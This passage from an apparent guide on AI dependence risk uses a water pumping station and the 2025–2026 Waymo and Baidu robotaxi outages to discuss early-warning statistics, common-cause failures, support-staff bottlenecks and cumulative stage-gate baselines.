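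Here *x* is the deviation in a given hour, φ is the share of it that remains an hour later, and ε is a new random disturbance with variance σ². Autocorrelation, the similarity between each reading and the one before, equals φ in this model. If φ is 0.5, a deviation halves in one hour. If φ rises to 0.8, halving takes about three hours, and the variance roughly doubles because more of each old disturbance remains when new ones arrive. Researchers call this slower recovery "critical slowing down" and have proposed rising autocorrelation and variance as warnings that a system is close to collapse.

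The evidence that slowing warns of collapse is mixed. Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012) found signs of slowing in the frequency of the western North American power grid before its blackout of 10 August 1996. But studying systems known to have collapsed exaggerates how well the warnings work. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) found a higher rate of false alarms when they selected simulated systems that had collapsed purely by chance. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) looked for rising variance and autocorrelation before 105 epileptic seizures in 28 people and found no evidence of slowing.

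At the station, harmless changes could cause a false alarm. A new housing estate makes demand less regular, which raises the variance even if the controller works as well as before. A gauge that averages its readings over a longer period raises the autocorrelation. Frequent testing also adds false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces two or three a year by chance. Small changes take months to confirm, because the owner needs more than three months of hourly readings both before and after the change to tell an autocorrelation of 0.55 from one of 0.50.

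For detecting dependence, missed warnings are a bigger problem than false ones. A good AI may hold the level steadier than the old controller did, so variance and autocorrelation both improve even as the operators forget how to run the pumps. The owner can get a clearer answer by causing a small disturbance, such as raising the target level by 10 cm, and timing how long the reservoir takes to settle, once with the AI and once with the old controller. Variance and autocorrelation can suggest when to run that test, but they are too unreliable to decide a stage gate.

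### Dependence shared between sites

A station can pass all its own tests and still depend on something that could fail at every site at once. The beta-factor model, which safety engineers use for redundant equipment, gives a simple estimate of this risk. It assumes that a fraction β of each site's outages comes from a shared cause that stops all the sites together. If each site is without its AI for a fraction *Q* of the time, two sites are both without it for

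$$P_{\text{both}}=\beta Q+\bigl((1-\beta)Q\bigr)^2$$

The first term covers shared outages, and the second covers separate outages that happen to overlap. Suppose *Q* is 1%. If all outages are independent, β is zero and outages coincide 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of outages are shared, they coincide 0.1% + 0.008%, or about 0.11%, of the time, which is nine and a half hours a year. That is about eleven times as long, although each site is still available 99% of the time.

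Nearly all of the overlap now comes from shared causes. Halving the outages that affect only one site would reduce the nine and a half hours of overlap by about half an hour, while halving the shared outages would reduce it by more than four hours. The vendor could reduce shared outages by updating a few stations at a time, and each owner could help by keeping a fallback that works without the vendor's servers or the internet.

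The model is crude for a large group of sites because it treats every shared cause as stopping all of them, whereas a bad update might disable only 12 of 50 stations. β is also hard to estimate. Engineers often assume 1 to 10% for hardware, but identical copies of an AI model share all its faults, so β could be much higher. The vendor's records can help if they give the cause and exact time of each outage.

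Sites can also depend on the same support staff, and that dependence may not show up as an outage until many sites need help at the same time.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

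The city's transport agency described the effects to the state regulator in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments.

| Measure | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the outage area, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 | Waymo |
| Stops of more than two minutes | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Reported incidents with driverless cars, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42, against 6 a week earlier | The city |
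| Dispatchers' calls to Waymo's emergency hotline | 31, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total | The city |
| Longest delay to an ambulance | 40 minutes | The city |

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo counted 62 cars that its own crews or tow trucks had to retrieve, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, reported at least 63 manual retrievals. Both sources also refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that figure is the number of stops, and each car stopped about twice on average.

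Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. That record became less relevant as the fleet grew. Suppose a support centre can answer 60 requests an hour and normally receives 20. Cars rarely wait, and if the fleet doubles, 40 requests an hour still cause little delay. But an outage that once brought 50 requests an hour now brings 100. The queue grows by 40 an hour, and after three hours 120 cars are waiting, the last of them for two hours. The average waiting time on normal days gives almost no warning of this. A better signal comes from multiplying the requests per car in small outages by the current fleet size and comparing the result with what the staff can answer.

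An earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, had given warning that the hotline could fail. SFMTA recounts that dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response, and that Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. This was a near miss for the system that helps emergency crews, even if no car did anything unusual. In December, a staff member spent 53 minutes on a call to the hotline, mostly on hold, and the mayor again contacted the company directly.

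Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, so testing one car more thoroughly would probably not have revealed the problem. City supervisor Myrna Melgar similarly told KQED after a hearing in March 2026 that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day."

The evidence does not show how much harm the cars added to that of the outage, and SFMTA acknowledges that the two are hard to separate. City staff prioritized emergency work over recording incidents, so the 42 reports are probably an undercount. The city also had no access to Waymo's data on where the cars stopped and for how long. Nobody knows how the same evening would have gone with ordinary taxis, but the ambulance delay and the blocked fire crews are specific, recorded effects.

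Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce their dependence on remote staff, but it also gives the AI more authority in unusual conditions. This change needs its own stage gate, starting with a replay of the December outage. San Francisco asked regulators for another safeguard: emergency plans that companies test in exercises with the city and update as their fleets grow.

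### Similar events in 2026

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped across Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, and police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Passengers were stuck for hours and videos showed other vehicles running into stopped cars, though no injuries were reported (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026). China then stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles (S&P Global, *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*). This outage is closer to the beta-factor model than the San Francisco case was, because the trouble seems to have begun inside the system.

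Waymo had more trouble in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday, when some of its cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). On 18 November, several caused jams on flooded streets during a storm, and the company paused its service, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

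Sorting an incident log by effect can reveal a pattern that sorting by cause hides. Waymo cars blocked the same city's streets three times in a year, each time in unusual conditions, but a log sorted by cause would list a power cut, flat batteries and a flood only once each. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links such surprises to the company's expansion, which had reached 15 American cities by August. More cars in more cities will produce more incidents even if each car is as safe as before, so the owner of any growing system should track both the incident rate per unit and the largest number of units that fail together.

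Waymo seems to have responded faster to the November storm than it did in December 2025. The company said it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before pausing at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). In December 2025, it suspended service more than three and a half hours after firefighters reached the burning substation. An early pause keeps the streets clearer but removes a means of transport during an emergency, and this loss grows as residents rely more on robotaxis.

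### Small losses that add up

The stage gates can also fail when expansion is gradual. Suppose the owner of the pumping station makes five changes over several years and, after each one, tests recovery with the AI switched off. The table gives the true average loss, which the tests can only estimate.

| Change | Loss (hours of full supply) | Increase since the previous step | Increase since the original |
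|---|---|---|---|
| None (before AI) | 0.6 | – | – |
| Staff stop making their own demand forecasts | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| AI recommends pump speeds | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| AI sets speeds while the level is above 2.8 m | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| AI may let the level fall to 2.5 m | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Nobody is on site at night | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With ten runs per condition, the comparison has a margin of error of about 0.38 hours. If the owner compares each step only with the one before, an increase of 0.1 hours is far too small to detect. All five changes are likely to pass, although together they nearly double the loss. Comparing each step with the original station would probably reveal the problem by the fourth or fifth change.

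Every gate should therefore use the baseline from before the first stage. The owner also needs to set a limit in advance on the total increase in recovery time, because no number of tests can prove that recovery is exactly as fast as it used to be. If the limit is 0.3 hours, the tests have to show that the increase is below 0.3 hours even after allowing for the margin of error. Finding no clear difference isn't enough, since a careless owner could get that result by running very few tests. With 30 runs per condition the margin is about 0.2 hours, so the measured increase over the baseline can be at most about 0.1 hours.

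Resetting the baseline can disable the CUSUM test in the same way. If drills take two minutes longer each year and the owner replaces the baseline with last year's average, each drill exceeds the baseline by only about two minutes. This is less than the allowance of 2.5, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero. After five years the drill takes 30 minutes instead of 20, and the test may never have raised an alarm.

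Changes that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. At a shortfall of 100 cubic metres an hour, a full reservoir lasts ten hours, and the staff originally needed four hours to restore the supply. If the normal level drops from 3.0 m to 2.6 m, the water lasts six hours, which is still enough. If the staff instead come to need seven hours, ten hours of water is also enough. With both changes, the reservoir reaches its lowest safe level an hour before they finish. Each gate therefore has to test the station with every earlier change in place.

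Some of the added loss may come from the town's growth rather than AI. Engineers can estimate that share by rerunning the old controller in the simulator with today's demand. They should keep the original baseline and report this result beside it, since the town loses the water whatever the cause.

An owner may reasonably decide that lower bills are worth a slower recovery, but should weigh the full 0.5 hours when deciding. If the total is over the limit, undoing the latest change may not be enough, because the earlier ones caused most of the loss. The owner can raise the normal water level within a day and put someone back on the night shift within weeks. Retraining staff to forecast demand may take months, so it should begin as soon as the drills start taking longer.
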